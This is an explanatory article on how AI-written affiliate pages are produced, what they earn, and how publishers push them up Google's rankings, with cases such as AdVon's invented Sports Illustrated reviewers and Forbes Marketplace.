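# AI-written blogs, affiliate links and search rankings

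## What are affiliate links, and how does a search engine rank pages?

An affiliate link sends readers to a shop and includes a tag that identifies the publisher. If a reader follows the link and buys something, the shop pays the publisher a commission. Bloggers, newspapers and review sites have earned money this way since the 1990s, and many of them rely on search engines to bring in readers. In the past few years, some publishers have begun to use language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write the pages around the links, such as "10 best air purifiers" or "how to descale a kettle". A single site sometimes has thousands of these pages. Complaints about them range from cluttered search results to dangerous advice. Judging these complaints requires some knowledge of how affiliate links pay publishers and how search engines decide which pages to show.

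### One sale, step by step

Suppose someone searches for "best headphones for running", opens a blog post and clicks on a $100 pair. The link leads to Amazon, and its address ends in something like "tag=runblog-20", which identifies the blog. Under Amazon's *Associates Program Policies*, the click opens a session that ends after 24 hours, when the reader places an order, or when the reader returns through another affiliate's link, whichever comes first. If the reader puts the headphones in the basket during the session but orders later, the blog still earns its commission as long as the order is completed within 89 days of the click. A cancelled or returned order earns nothing. Amazon pays about 60 days after the end of the month.

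The commission depends on the kind of product. Amazon's *Associates Program Standard Commission Income Statement* gives 3% for headphones, so the blog earns $3 on a $100 pair. For the same $100, it would earn $4.50 on kitchen goods, $1 on groceries and $10 on luxury beauty products.

Under Amazon's terms, a blog earns a commission on nearly anything the reader buys in the session, even if the reader clicks on recommended headphones and buys a garden hose instead. Amazon is therefore paying the affiliate for sending a shopper. The quality of the advice affects the arrangement only marginally, in that Amazon forbids misleading claims about products and a disappointed buyer may return the purchase.

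Many other shops work through an affiliate network, a company that handles the tracking and payments. On the network Awin, a click places a cookie, a small text file, in the reader's browser. According to Awin's *Understanding cookies in affiliate marketing*, the cookie's contents include the identities of the shop and the affiliate, the time of the click and the commission due. When the reader buys something, a tracking pixel (a scrap of code on the shop's site) reports the order, and the network credits the affiliate. The cookie typically lasts 30 days, according to Awin's *Tracking FAQs*, and if the reader has clicked on several affiliates' links, the affiliate whose link was clicked last gets the commission.

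Because the commission goes to the last affiliate link clicked before a purchase, a blogger may spend a month testing headphones and convince a reader to buy a pair, but earn nothing if the reader then buys through another site's link. Searches that begin with "best" or end with "review" come from people who are close to buying, so those are the searches worth competing for.

### Who wants what

In *Partnërka in Crime*, Le Pochat, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe affiliates who promote merchants' products for a commission, with networks mediating between the two. They studied deceptive offers, which they collected from 23 listing services where affiliates look for things to promote, so dishonest merchants use the same arrangement as honest ones.

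Merchants like the arrangement because they pay only when a sale happens. The Performance Marketing Association's *PMA Study* (2025) put American spending on affiliate marketing at $13.62 billion in 2024 and the resulting sales at $113 billion, or 9.4% of American online retail. The sales figure probably overstates the effect of affiliates, because the association represents the industry and affiliate tracking credits an affiliate with a sale even when the reader would have bought anyway. For Britain, TechRound reports trade-association figures of £1.8 billion spent on 357 million transactions in 2025. That is about £5 a transaction, so affiliates need a large number of them.

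The affiliate wants many visitors who are ready to buy, at the lowest possible cost. Readers want to know which headphones to get. Google takes no share of the affiliate's commission. It depends on search advertising and needs people to keep coming back, so it has a reason to show them good reviews.

Amazon doesn't let affiliates put tagged shop links directly into search results. Any search listing, paid or unpaid, must lead to the affiliate's own site, where the reader has to click again to reach the shop. That site must also contain original content, so affiliates need material to publish there.

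A high ranking can bring that page trust as well as visitors. Affiliate marketing depends on the customer's trust in the affiliate, as Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, a year-long study of product-review searches. Readers have no particular reason to trust a blog they have never heard of, but they often trust their search engine, and some of that trust passes to the blog it ranks first. Earlier user studies cited in the paper suggest how easily this can happen, since lay users in Germany knew little about search engine optimisation, and people with less knowledge tended to trust Google more. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that affiliates then have reason to work on their rankings instead of their reviews. This is an argument about incentives, and plenty of affiliates do test what they recommend. But testing costs money, and a reader who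 arrives from a search can't easily tell who has done it.

### From crawling to ranking

Google's search engine works in three stages, according to the company's guide for site owners. In the first, crawling, automated programs download pages. They find new ones mainly by following links from pages they have already visited, or from a list that the site's owner submits. In the second stage, indexing, Google analyses each page and decides whether to store it in the index, the database from which it draws its results. It groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so it is likely to show an original review instead of a straight copy. Google does not guarantee that it will index a page, and low quality is one of the reasons it gives for leaving a page out. In the third stage, Google selects and orders the pages that match a user's query. It sells advertisements, but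 it does not accept payment to rank a page higher in the organic, or unpaid, results.

Much of what outsiders know about ranking comes from litigation. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) decided on remedies in the government's antitrust case against Google, and its opinion uses testimony and internal documents to describe the ranking system. Google crawls trillions of pages, many of them spam or duplicates, and gives them scores that help it decide which to keep and how often to crawl them again. It ranks pages using signals, which are measurements of a page or of how people respond to it. The simplest signals are counts. Google's engineers combine these into further signals, and combine those again, to produce a few top-level signals, including quality and popularity, that go into a page's final score.

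The oldest kind of signal is the words on the page. A search engine has to identify a page's topic, such as headphones, before it can do anything else. Exact matches matter less than they once did. Google's guide to its ranking systems describes several AI systems that relate words to concepts, so a page can now match a query without containing all of its words.

Links from other sites form another kind. PageRank, part of Google since its launch, treats a link as a vote whose weight depends on the page that casts it. In a common textbook form, the score of a page $p$ is

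$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

where $N$ is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page $q$ that links to $p$, $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$, and $d$ is a constant usually set near 0.85. Each page thus divides its own score among the pages it links to. One link from a major newspaper can outweigh hundreds from unknown blogs. Google has changed the method a great deal since then. An internal document that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes describes PageRank as relating to a page's distance "from a known good source", and as one input to the quality score.

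Google ranks mainly page by page but also uses site-wide signals, though a good site doesn't guarantee a good position for every page on it. Searchers' clicks also affect rankings. The court's opinion describes a signal called Navboost, which draws on how often people clicked on a given page after a given query.

None of these signals directly measures whether the reviewer wore the headphones. Google says its system for reviews aims to reward insightful analysis and original research by people who know the subject. But software has to infer those qualities from what it can observe, much of which a publisher can imitate. Google also keeps the weights of its signals secret, so outsiders have to experiment or look for correlations to learn what works. Much of that research comes from firms that sell advice on ranking.

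### Telling the search engine that a link is commercial

Paid links can distort rankings that count links as votes, so Google asks publishers to mark them in the page's code, where readers don't normally see the label. Google provides three labels: rel="sponsored" for advertisements and paid placements, rel="ugc" for links that users post in comments and forums, and rel="nofollow" for other links that the publisher would rather not vouch for. Google generally doesn't follow links with these labels.

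In *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021), Google wrote that using affiliate links to earn money is "fine" in general, but that sites should mark them as sponsored. It warned that sites that fail to do so risk a penalty, either automatic or from a human reviewer. Days later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2021), a trade-press report, cited two Google employees as confirming that the older nofollow label was also acceptable.

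The label affects the ranking credit that the link would otherwise pass from the blog to the shop. It doesn't count against the blog post, which can rank well even if every link is labelled. The label also doesn't inform readers, and what publishers must disclose to them is a separate legal matter.

### Affiliate marketing, SEO and spam

Arguments about these pages often confuse affiliate marketing, search engine optimisation (SEO) and spam. Affiliate marketing is a way of earning money, and it doesn't have to involve search engines. A podcaster can do it by reading out a tagged link. SEO means shaping pages and sites so that they rank higher. A hospital with nothing to sell does it when it gives its page on measles a clear title and makes it load quickly. Spam, in the context of search, means content or behaviour intended to manipulate rankings in ways that the search engine's rules forbid.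 A spammer may make money from advertisements or fraud without using affiliate links. A site that tests headphones properly, optimises its headings and earns commissions is doing affiliate marketing and SEO, but not spam.

Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use search engine optimisation (SEO), so using it does not in itself make a page spam. They call SEO a "double-edged sword" because the techniques that make a good page easier to find also raise the ranking of a bad one. They also cite a user study of medical websites in which people judged the more heavily optimised pages to be less expert.

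In practice, these kinds of sites are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Two of the paper's authors independently sorted the sites that appeared most often in product-review results into seven classes, including magazines, content farms (sites that produce low-effort pages in bulk to catch search traffic) and spam. They agreed about three-quarters of the time. Seven of their disagreements were over whether a site was a magazine or a content farm, and five were over whether it was a content farm or spam. An ordinary reader, with less expertise and only a few seconds to look, would presumably do worse.

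### From keyword stuffing to language models

Publishers were filling pages for search engines long before software could write. The search engines of the 1990s relied heavily on matching words, so publishers repeated a phrase dozens of times, sometimes in white text on a white background. People called this keyword stuffing. It cost almost nothing, but anyone who saw the text knew at once that something was wrong.

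Article spinners were programs that turned one page into many. The publisher wrote a template with alternatives at various points (cheap, affordable, inexpensive), and the program picked among them. Ten such points with three options each yield 59,049 versions. These tended to read like bad translations, but their wording differed enough that a search engine might not group them as copies.

The content farms of about 2010 produced readable text by paying people to write it. Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, chose topics based on what people searched for and what advertisers would pay, then commissioned articles from freelancers for around $15 each. The articles were grammatical and on topic but often thin, because $15 paid for little research. Google announced its Panda system in 2011 to favour original and higher-quality content, and followed it in 2012 with Penguin, which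 targeted manipulative links. It later absorbed both into its main ranking systems.

Before language models, a publisher had to choose between cheap text and fluent text. A current model can write a thousand words of clean, well-organised prose for a few cents or less, and it can word every page differently so the pages don't look like copies of one another. But it can't use a pair of headphones for a month before reviewing them.

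The incentive is the same as it was in 2010. A publisher earns the $3 commission on a pair of headphones whether a person or an AI wrote the page. When an article cost $15, the first five sales only covered the writing, so it made sense to write only for queries that looked likely to sell five pairs. At a few cents a page, one sale pays for dozens of pages, so the publisher can afford to write for queries that hardly anyone types and see which ones make money.

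## How is an AI-written affiliate page made, and what does it earn?

A publisher who wants pages for thousands of rare search queries has to find the queries, get a page written for each, add products and put the pages online. Software can now do nearly all of this, and two people who built such sites in early 2026 described how. *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes a site of marketing statistics that Yesilyurt set up to see which crawlers would visit. He works for Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. *I built an AI content site. Google killed it* (Dawid.AI, 2026) describes Listicler, a site of software reviews with affiliate links. Dawid.AI wrote none of the reviews himself. Yesilyurt's site had no reviews, but the same process would produce them just as easily.

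### From a list of queries to a live site

The quickest way to get a long list of queries is to combine two short ones. Yesilyurt combined 300 topics with 200 countries to get 60,000 titles. A shopping site can do the same with products and circumstances (small rooms, pets, smoke, under $100), and a language model can suggest more of both. Most of the resulting queries are "long-tail", meaning specific searches that few people make and few pages compete for. A bulk publisher keeps even the queries it has nothing to say about, which a careful publisher would remove. It may end up with one page for pet owners and another for smokers that recommend the same air purifier, with reasons the model made up to fit each title.

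The publisher drafts the pages by writing one prompt with a fixed outline and a gap for the topic, which a script sends to the model over and over. Yesilyurt's outline called for a title, a short description, five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers. His script kept 50 requests running at once and finished all 60,000 pages in under half an hour. Dawid.AI used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with separate commands for researching a tool, writing a review and writing a "best of" list.

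A careful publisher would have someone who knows the subject rework the draft, and many companies say they do something like this. Ahrefs' *AI in Content Marketing* (2025), a survey of marketers by a firm that sells SEO tools, found that only 4% published purely AI-generated text and that 80% checked AI text by hand for accuracy. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how much checking is done. Lakhani's *Should Affiliates use AI Content To Rank?* (2025) also advises affiliates to check the facts and add personal experience. Without this work, the page reaches customers before anyone who knows the product has read it.

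The page then needs product facts. A model can recall some specifications from its training data, but these may be out of date or wrong, so a better system fetches current data and adds it to the prompt. Amazon supplies affiliates with product text, images and prices through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Publishers may show a price only if Amazon supplies it, and must refresh stored product data after 24 hours. Amazon forbids them from copying customer reviews or star ratings from its site. Publishers are also responsible for accuracy, and Amazon's example of an error is an affiliate advertising a 64 GB phone as having 128 GB.

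Fetching the data helps. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes a system that writes advertisements for an online shop from live product data, and reports fewer errors as a result. But product data consists largely of the seller's claims. It can keep a model from misquoting those claims, but a careful publisher would have to buy the product and measure it to check whether they are true. Yesilyurt's production line had no such data to quote, because his prompt simply asked the model for projections for 2026. The site looked like a statistics service, but its numbers didn't come from a survey.

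A simple script can insert the links by adding the publisher's tag to each product's address. It matters more whether the publisher chooses the products or the links first. A careful reviewer picks the best headphones and then looks for a shop that pays commission on them, and sometimes there isn't one. Dawid.AI got affiliate links for about 70 software tools and then ordered five lists and three blog posts around each, so a tool with no affiliate programme could not get the same coverage, however good it was.

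Publishers also use affiliate links to decide what to write next. Amazon lets affiliates put different tags on different links, so they can see which links bring in money and produce more pages of the same kind. This has become harder because Amazon has stopped reporting sales by product and now requires more sales before it breaks results down by tag, according to eMarketer's *Amazon cuts affiliate commissions by up to 50%, raising pressure on publishers*.

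Publishing is the easiest part. Yesilyurt kept his text in a database and had a hosting service assemble each page on request. Dawid.AI typed a single command. After months of adding a few pages a day, he used it to put more than 600 online at once. Within three days, Listicler's daily impressions on Google (the number of times its pages appeared in search results) fell from over 10,000 to about 50. He blames publishing so many pages at once, possibly combined with a change in Google's ranking systems.

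A careful publisher would have an editor read every page before it was published, and again when the product changed. At ten minutes a page, one editor would need about five years to read 60,000 pages.

### Why the text reads like a tester's

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, including many product reviews. Most of those reviewers had used the product, so they wrote things like "after two weeks of running, the ear cups still feel snug". When a prompt asks for a review, sentences like that are likely continuations, so the model can produce one even if nobody has tested the product.

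Developers train models to be honest, and a current model will generally say, if asked, that it has never worn headphones. But the publisher asks only for a confident, helpful review. Even a model that avoids the word "I" may write that the ear cups "stay comfortable on long runs", and most readers will assume that someone tested them while running.

A publisher can also explicitly ask the model to pretend it has used a product. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) includes a prompt for fake customer reviews that instructs the model to add memories "to suggest genuine product use" and a few grammatical mistakes. Neither people nor software could tell the results from real reviews. These were short product-page reviews, though, and a long buying guide gives a suspicious reader more evidence to judge by. Dawid.AI had a similar idea for a future site, with invented first-hand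 experience, an invented author and made-up research, on the grounds that Google can't verify any of it.

One contractor, AdVon Commerce, supplied reviews with invented authors to established publications, including Sports Illustrated. For the news site Futurism, Maggie Harrison Dupré interviewed a writer who started at AdVon on a few cents a word and was later paid even less to polish drafts from MEL, the company's in-house AI system. Futurism's *Cleaning Up the Slop* reports that insiders who used MEL to produce buying guides said they had never tested the products. McClatchy, a newspaper publisher, deleted hundreds of AdVon's pieces, by at least 14 fake authors, from more than 20 newspapers after Futurism sent it questions. AdVon has said it uses AI responsibly together with human writers and editors.

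People did work on those drafts, so the phrase "human review" shouldn't be very reassuring. An editor who has never used the blender can fix a clumsy sentence about it but can't tell whether it leaks.

### Two pages for one search

Suppose someone searches for "best air purifier for a small room". The bulk publisher's page might open with a paragraph on the importance of clean air, then list ten purifiers, each with pros, cons and a tagged link. The pros come from the sellers' descriptions ("covers up to 500 square feet"). The cons are common complaints about purifiers in general, such as the price of filters. A buying guide and a list of common questions fill the rest. The page takes seconds to produce, and much of it may well be true.

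A reviewer who tests air purifiers would begin with the size of the room. A bedroom of 10 by 12 feet with an 8-foot ceiling holds 960 cubic feet of air. To clean that air five times an hour, a purifier has to deliver about 80 cubic feet of clean air a minute. Many manufacturers publish this figure, called the clean air delivery rate, but they usually measure it at the highest fan speed, which may be too loud to sleep beside.

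The reviewer buys six purifiers, lights an incense stick in a closed bedroom and measures how quickly each machine clears the smoke on a setting that lets people sleep, using a particle meter. A purifier rated at 120 might manage only 40 on that setting, which would make it a poor choice for this bedroom. An AI model working from the seller's data could not detect this. The reviewer also takes photographs, which give readers some evidence that the test happened, and may notice a bright blue light that won't switch off.

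At $80 each, the six purifiers cost $480, and the reviewer hasn't written a word yet.

### The shape of an AI-written post

AI-written pages also tend to be organised alike, even when their wording differs. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) measured this on company blogs, which aren't affiliate pages but also exist largely to attract search traffic. The study started with 2,250 posts that 268 companies had published before ChatGPT's release. A language model reconstructed the brief that each post's writer might have received. Five models, including the one that reconstructed the briefs, then each wrote a post from every brief, producing 11,250 AI versions to compare with the originals.

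Another model answered a long list of questions about every post, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section. As a check, two people answered some of the same questions, and they agreed with the model about 95% of the time. Madler then trained a classifier on the answers to the 176 questions about structure, leaving out those about style. On posts from companies not in its training data, the classifier scored 97.0 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on human posts and on AI posts. It got 29 of 1,740 posts wrong. When Madler had each model reword its own posts, 73% of their 13-word sequences changed, but the score only fell to 96.1.

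Madler calls the typical AI product a "tidy, self-announcing" post. It opens with its thesis and a preview of its sections, contrasts a modern approach with an outdated one, explains in a confident institutional voice and restates the thesis at the end. Human posts varied much more. Of the posts with the most unusual structures, 146 were by people and 2 by AI, although the collection had five times as many AI posts as human ones.

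Some of that gap may come from the human writers knowing their companies and customers, whereas the models had only a brief, rather than from how models write. Affiliate pages made in bulk are also written from a brief, usually a thinner one, so the pattern may well carry over to them, but the study didn't test any. It also didn't include drafts that people had revised, and a publisher who knows about the pattern could ask for a different outline. Madler also runs Sitefire, which helps businesses get their pages into AI answers, and both human annotators have ties to the company. Detecting unedited text doesn't require analyzing its structure, since two detectors that look at surface features such as wording got a perfect score. Structure is more useful once someone has reworded the text to get past those detectors.

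### What a page earns

Take an illustrative case. A thousand people visit a page, 5% of them click the link to the shop, and 4% of those buy something. The average order is $60 and the commission is 4%. Fifty people reach the shop, two of them buy, and the publisher earns $4.80, or about half a cent per visit. A page that cost $C$ to produce therefore breaks even after

$$V = \frac{C}{k\,b\,o\,r + a}$$

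visits, where $k$ is the share of visitors who click, $b$ the share of those who buy, $o$ the average order, $r$ the commission rate and $a$ the advertising income per visit, which is zero for the moment. An article that cost $100 to commission from a person needs about 20,800 visits. One that cost 20 cents to generate needs about 42.

Real commission rates change these numbers considerably. An air purifier probably counts as a home product. Amazon's American rate table gave affiliates 3% for that category in early 2026, while its Canadian table gives 9%. eMarketer, citing the trade magazine Adweek, reports that Amazon has since cut commissions by up to half for some publishers, and that the cuts reached the United States in March 2026.

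Publishers seldom disclose their click and purchase rates, so the 5% and 4% are assumptions. The formula multiplies them, so halving either one doubles the visits a page needs.

Display advertising earns money even when nobody buys anything, so it suits pages such as "how to descale a kettle", whose readers may not be shopping. The last row of the table assumes $5 of advertising income per 1,000 visits, again only as an illustration.

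| Case | Income per 1,000 visits | Visits to recover $100 | Visits to recover 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, 4% commission | $4.80 | 20,800 | 42 |
| Home products, US, 3% | $3.60 | 27,800 | 56 |
| Home products, Canada, 9% | $10.80 | 9,300 | 19 |
| Groceries, US, 1% | $1.20 | 83,300 | 167 |
| Luxury beauty, US, 10% | $12.00 | 8,300 | 17 |
| Starting case, commission halved | $2.40 | 41,700 | 83 |
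| Starting case plus advertising | $9.80 | 10,200 | 20 |

In the last row, more than half of the income comes from advertisements, so the publisher hardly depends on purifier sales. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that sites with mostly AI-written prose rely on basic advertising services and one-off visits. Eighteen of these sites, all paid through one advertising account, held over 290,000 posts.

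The reviewer who tests products does badly in every row. At 3%, paying for the six purifiers alone would take about 133,000 visits. Good advice might persuade more readers to click and buy, but that can raise earnings only so much. With equal traffic, a $100 article has to earn 500 times as much per visit as a 20-cent one to break even.

However, that 500-fold gap depends on leaving out the cost of people's work on AI-written posts. *AI Content Is 4.7x Cheaper Than Human Content* (Law, 2025) reports costs from the same Ahrefs survey of 879 marketers, who put the average AI-generated blog post at $131 and the average human-written one at $611. The model's output accounts for very little of the $131, so most of it presumably pays for people to plan, check and edit. At $4.80 per 1,000 visits, the AI-generated post would need about 27,300 visits to cover its cost and the human-written one about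 127,300, which is less than five times as many.

At the other extreme, Yesilyurt's site cost less than $10 in OpenAI fees, about $10 for a year's use of the web address and nothing for hosting. That works out to a thirtieth of a cent per page. If the site had carried affiliate links and earned $4.80 per 1,000 visits, it would have covered its costs after about 4,200 visits, or one for every 14 pages. But those visits would have to come from people, and about 98% of requests to the site came from bots. Yesilyurt expected Google to drop most of the pages within months, and advised readers not to build such a site for traffic.

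Listicler did have affiliate links, and its finances look worse. It cost about $40, not counting a Claude subscription that Dawid.AI was already paying for. Google showed its pages 296,000 times, which produced 187 clicks. At the illustrative rate, those visitors would have brought in 90 cents, below Amazon's $10 minimum for a bank transfer. To recover the $40, Listicler would have had to earn about 21 cents per visitor, or 45 times the illustrative rate. This is possible, since some software companies pay far more per sale than Amazon does, but Dawid.AI reports no affiliate income.

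Cheap pages make the most sense in bulk, because a few successes can cover many failures. With $2,000, a publisher can buy 20 articles at $100 or 10,000 at 20 cents, and in the starting case either batch needs about 417,000 visits to break even. The 20 articles must average about 20,800 visits each, so a few failures make breaking even much harder. The batch of 10,000 could break even if only 100 articles attracted visitors, provided those averaged about 4,200 visits each. This works only if pages succeed or fail independently, but Listicler's older pages lost their place in Google's results along with its 600 new ones.

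## How are such pages pushed up the search results?

Yesilyurt and Dawid.AI built their pages for almost nothing and got almost no human visitors. To earn commissions, a publisher also needs Google to rank the pages, and Google relies on signals such as words that match the search, links and a site's record. These signals are useful because good pages tend to acquire them without deliberate effort by the publisher. For example, people who know about coffee grinders write a lot about them, and others link to what they write. A publisher without that knowledge has to get the same signals some other way.

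### Covering rare queries

The simplest way to push a page up the results is to answer a query that nobody else has answered, so that the page matches the searcher's words better than any other. A close match used to be decent evidence of quality because someone had to write the page, and whoever wrote a thousand words on descaling a particular espresso machine probably owned it. A bulk publisher can now cover that machine and 5,000 others without having seen any of them, and translate every page into languages with less competition. Google probably also has less evidence about which pages are good for these queries, since ten searches a month produce few clicks to learn from.

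This only pays if pages are very cheap to produce. At the illustrative $4.80 per 1,000 visits, a page with ten visits a month earns about 5 cents in that time. At that rate, a $100 article would take more than 170 years to pay for itself, while a 20-cent article would take about four months.

Large publishers cover rare queries as well. BuzzStream's *The Rise, Fall, and Recovery of Forbes Advisor (Study)* (2025) uses traffic estimates from Ahrefs to examine a commercial section of the Forbes website. BuzzStream sells software for requesting links from other sites. At the section's peak in April 2024, its currency-converter pages, one for each pair of currencies, drew about 6.6 million search visits a month. The page for US dollars and Nigerian naira drew 292,000 of these.

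Those pages did convert currencies. Pages that offer nothing useful are easy to spot side by side, because they share an outline and often whole sentences, with only the product or place changed. But a reader who arrives from a search sees only one of them, so can't make that comparison.

### Linking pages on one theme

A publisher with 200 pages about coffee can link them all together, so that the site looks like a specialist's. That may help all 200 pages, because some of Google's ranking signals apply to the whole site. Depth on one subject normally goes with expertise, because few people would spend months writing about coffee without learning something, but a language model can write the 200 pages in an afternoon.

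The links themselves can also raise a page's score. Take the textbook PageRank formula and a target page that links to $m$ supporting pages, each of which links only back to the target. Nobody outside the group links to any of them. Solving the equations for the two kinds of page gives

$$PR(\text{target}) = \frac{1 + dm}{(1 + d)N}$$

With $d = 0.85$, the target scores about 46 times as much as the average page on the web if it has 100 supporting pages, and about 460 times as much if it has 1,000. This works because the formula gives every page a small starting score, $(1-d)/N$, however worthless the page is, and the supporting pages pass most of theirs on to the target.

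A search engine can close this loophole by giving starting scores only to pages it already trusts. A group of pages with no links from outside then has no score to pass around, however many pages it contains. Google's internal description of PageRank as distance from "a known good source" suggests that Google does something similar. The cluster therefore needs links from outside, and the lack of them also makes it recognisable, because real coffee specialists get mentioned by other people who write about coffee.

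Forbes Advisor attracted outside links with pages of statistics. BuzzStream counted 1,800 such pages, which gained links from about 17,500 other sites in a year. A journalist searching for a figure on remote work finds one of these pages and cites it, and the new link helps the next journalist find it. Links within the site can then pass some of the ranking benefit to pages about insurance or credit cards, which earn commissions but hardly anyone would cite.

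### Invented authors and new dates

Google wants to reward expertise, and a named reviewer with relevant experience is some evidence of it. Outsiders can't tell whether a byline affects rankings directly, but it may help indirectly by persuading readers to click on a page or link to it. Some publishers invent reviewers, using a language model to write the biography and an image generator to make the face. Unlike a real reviewer, an invented one has no reputation to lose, and the publisher can quickly replace them. The most common sign of a fake is that the reviewer doesn't appear anywhere else.

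Dates are even easier to fake. Google favours recent pages for queries where age matters, such as a search for the best phones. But a new date is meaningful only if somebody has checked the products again. Nieman Lab noticed that The Spruce, a home-advice site, had published its "11 Best Air Purifiers of 2024" on 21 November 2023. This doesn't prove that nobody tested the purifiers, and magazines have long dated their issues ahead. A stronger sign that nobody has rechecked a list is a new year in the headline above the same products and text.

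### AdVon's reviewers

Sports Illustrated's website described Drew Ortiz as an outdoorsman who had grown up on a farm. One of his articles warned that volleyball was tricky to take up "without an actual ball to practice with". In November 2023 Futurism reported that he didn't seem to exist anywhere else, and that his portrait was for sale on a site for AI-generated headshots. That summer his profile had begun redirecting to "Sora Tanaka", a fitness enthusiast whose face came from the same site. The magazine put her name on his articles without telling readers.

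The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, deleted the authors after Futurism asked about them. The company said the reviews came from AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that people wrote and edited them. According to PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*, the magazine said that AdVon's writers had used pen names, which it did not condone, and that it had ended the partnership. The magazine's staff union said it was horrified.

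Futurism then obtained AdVon's training videos. In one, a manager enters a headline ("Best Bicycles for Kids") and some Amazon links, then clicks buttons until MEL, AdVon's AI system, has generated the whole article. MEL also generated text that described a vacuum cleaner as "lightweight and maneuverable" but listed top-heaviness among its faults. Another video, from December 2022, shows that AdVon recorded "AI" as the source of a yoga-mat list credited to "Damon Ward", whose name also appeared on product reviews for Sports Illustrated.

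AdVon didn't dispute that the authors were fake, but its lawyers maintained that people had written everything it supplied to Sports Illustrated and that it hadn't used MEL on articles before 2023. They sent editing histories as evidence, and one shows a 2,200-word volleyball review appearing within five minutes. A lawyer suggested that the writer had pasted it in from another program. Writers often do that, but AdVon didn't produce the earlier drafts when Futurism asked for them.

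Sports Illustrated's name also helped AdVon's founders promote SellerRocket, another company they ran. SellerRocket charged Amazon sellers a fee when an article featuring their product appeared, and more every month after that. In a promotional video, its manager googled "best ab roller", clicked on a Sports Illustrated review by Damon Ward and explained that shoppers trust a product more when a publisher features it.

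Indicator, a publication about online deception, estimates that AdVon produced between 10,000 and 90,000 reviews for more than 150 publishers. Some were recognizable by their repeated mistakes. Two guides to weightlifting belts in one newspaper switched to advice about fashion belts, and five microwave reviews in another turned into reviews of ordinary ovens.

Besides McClatchy, the Los Angeles Times and the owner of Yoga Journal told Futurism they had dropped AdVon over the quality of its work. USA Today still seemed to be publishing AdVon's reviews in 2024, after the paper's staff had complained about them. Its owner, Gannett, called them "arbitrage marketing efforts", meaning it bought search advertising to send people to the pages and earned money when they clicked through. The Arena Group later fired its chief executive and lost the rights to Sports Illustrated, though it is unclear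 how much the fake reviewers contributed to either.

### Buying old addresses and links

When the owner of a website gives up its address, or domain, somebody else can buy it, and links from other sites still lead there. Those links were good evidence about the people who used to run the site, but not about the buyer. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) gives the example of a former medical site that a buyer fills with casino pages.

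WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* features Nebojša Vujinović, who says he buys as many as ten established sites a day. He owns The Hairpin and The Frisky, once popular women's sites, and pope2you.net, a former official site of Pope Benedict XVI. The trade appears to be legal. Readers can usually recognize such a site by an abrupt change of subject, which they can check against an archived copy.

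Publishers can also buy links, either one at a time or from networks of sites set up to sell them. A link normally counts in a page's favour because somebody chose to give it, but a paid link is evidence only that the publisher had money. Buying links is also risky, because Google may later ignore them or count them against the page. Benton (2013) describes marketers who had filled the comment sections of other people's websites with links to their clients. After Google changed its policies, some of those links began to hurt the clients' rankings, and the marketers had to ask the same websites to delete them. Link networks also tend to leave patterns, such as dozens of unrelated blogs that all recommend the same casino and get no links from anyone else. If Google does measure distance from trusted sites, links from those blogs count for little anyway.

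Earning links honestly is slow and expensive. Forbes Advisor's former head of public relations told BuzzStream that the section had gained links from more than 70,000 sites since 2022. His team of up to 29 people ran surveys and ranked cities, then pitched the results to reporters. If all 29 cost $100,000 a year each for two years, which is only a guess, Forbes Advisor spent about $83 per linking site, enough to buy about 400 AI-written pages at 20 cents each. An unknown blog would probably have to spend more per site, since reporters are more willing to cite Forbes.

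### Renting a publisher's reputation

A publisher that can't wait for other sites to link to its pages can put them on a site that already has plenty of links. Search marketers call this "parasite SEO". A newspaper's record is reasonable evidence about its next article as long as the same editors are responsible for it, but that record is weak evidence about what another publisher puts in a section leased from the newspaper.

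Placing such pages on established websites worked well before ChatGPT. Snopes' *PureKana CBD Gummies Reviews on Google Are Fake* (2022) found local news sites carrying sponsored "reviews" of cannabis-extract sweets that no customer appeared to have written. Articles like these dominated Google's results for such products. Ahrefs says local newspapers often accept such material to make up for lost advertising. Other hosts may not know it is there. 404 Media reported AI-generated pages on domains belonging to Nvidia, Stanford and the US government.

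Forbes did it on a much larger scale. In 2024 its website ranked first on Google for "best cbd gummies" and second for both "best pet insurance" and "how to get rid of roaches", according to Lofgren's *Forbes Marketplace*. Lofgren, a search marketer who has made money from similar pages, found that a separate company, also called Forbes Marketplace, ran the sections where these pages appeared. Using Ahrefs data, he estimated that those sections got 27 million visits a month from search.

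A financial filing showed that Forbes had licensed its name to Marketplace and owned 39.5% of it. Forbes said in the filing that it controlled Marketplace through two board seats. Lofgren doubts this, because Marketplace had its own management and other investors. Whether Forbes had control matters because Google's original rule applied only to outsiders' pages that the host site did little to supervise.

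The filing also gives Marketplace's revenue as $22 million for the first nine months of 2021, which Lofgren projects to $29 million for the full year. He estimates that the sections averaged 3.4 million search visits a month, which works out at about 71 cents a visit, compared with half a cent for the illustrative air-purifier page. Banks and insurers pay far more for a customer than Amazon pays for a sale, and Lofgren mentions fees of $200 or more. His guess that annual revenue had reached $300–400 million by 2024 is much less reliable, because it assumes that revenue grew at least as fast as traffic.

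In a follow-up, *CNN and USA Today Have Fake Websites*, Lofgren argues that Marketplace also ran CNN Underscored Money and USA Today Blueprint. The CNN section looked like the rest of CNN's shopping coverage but ran on separate software, and its privacy policy named a company whose registered manager had the same name as Marketplace's finance chief. A USA Today Blueprint editor had an email address at Marketplace's domain. Lofgren presents all this as his belief, and he thinks CNN itself ran the rest of CNN Underscored.

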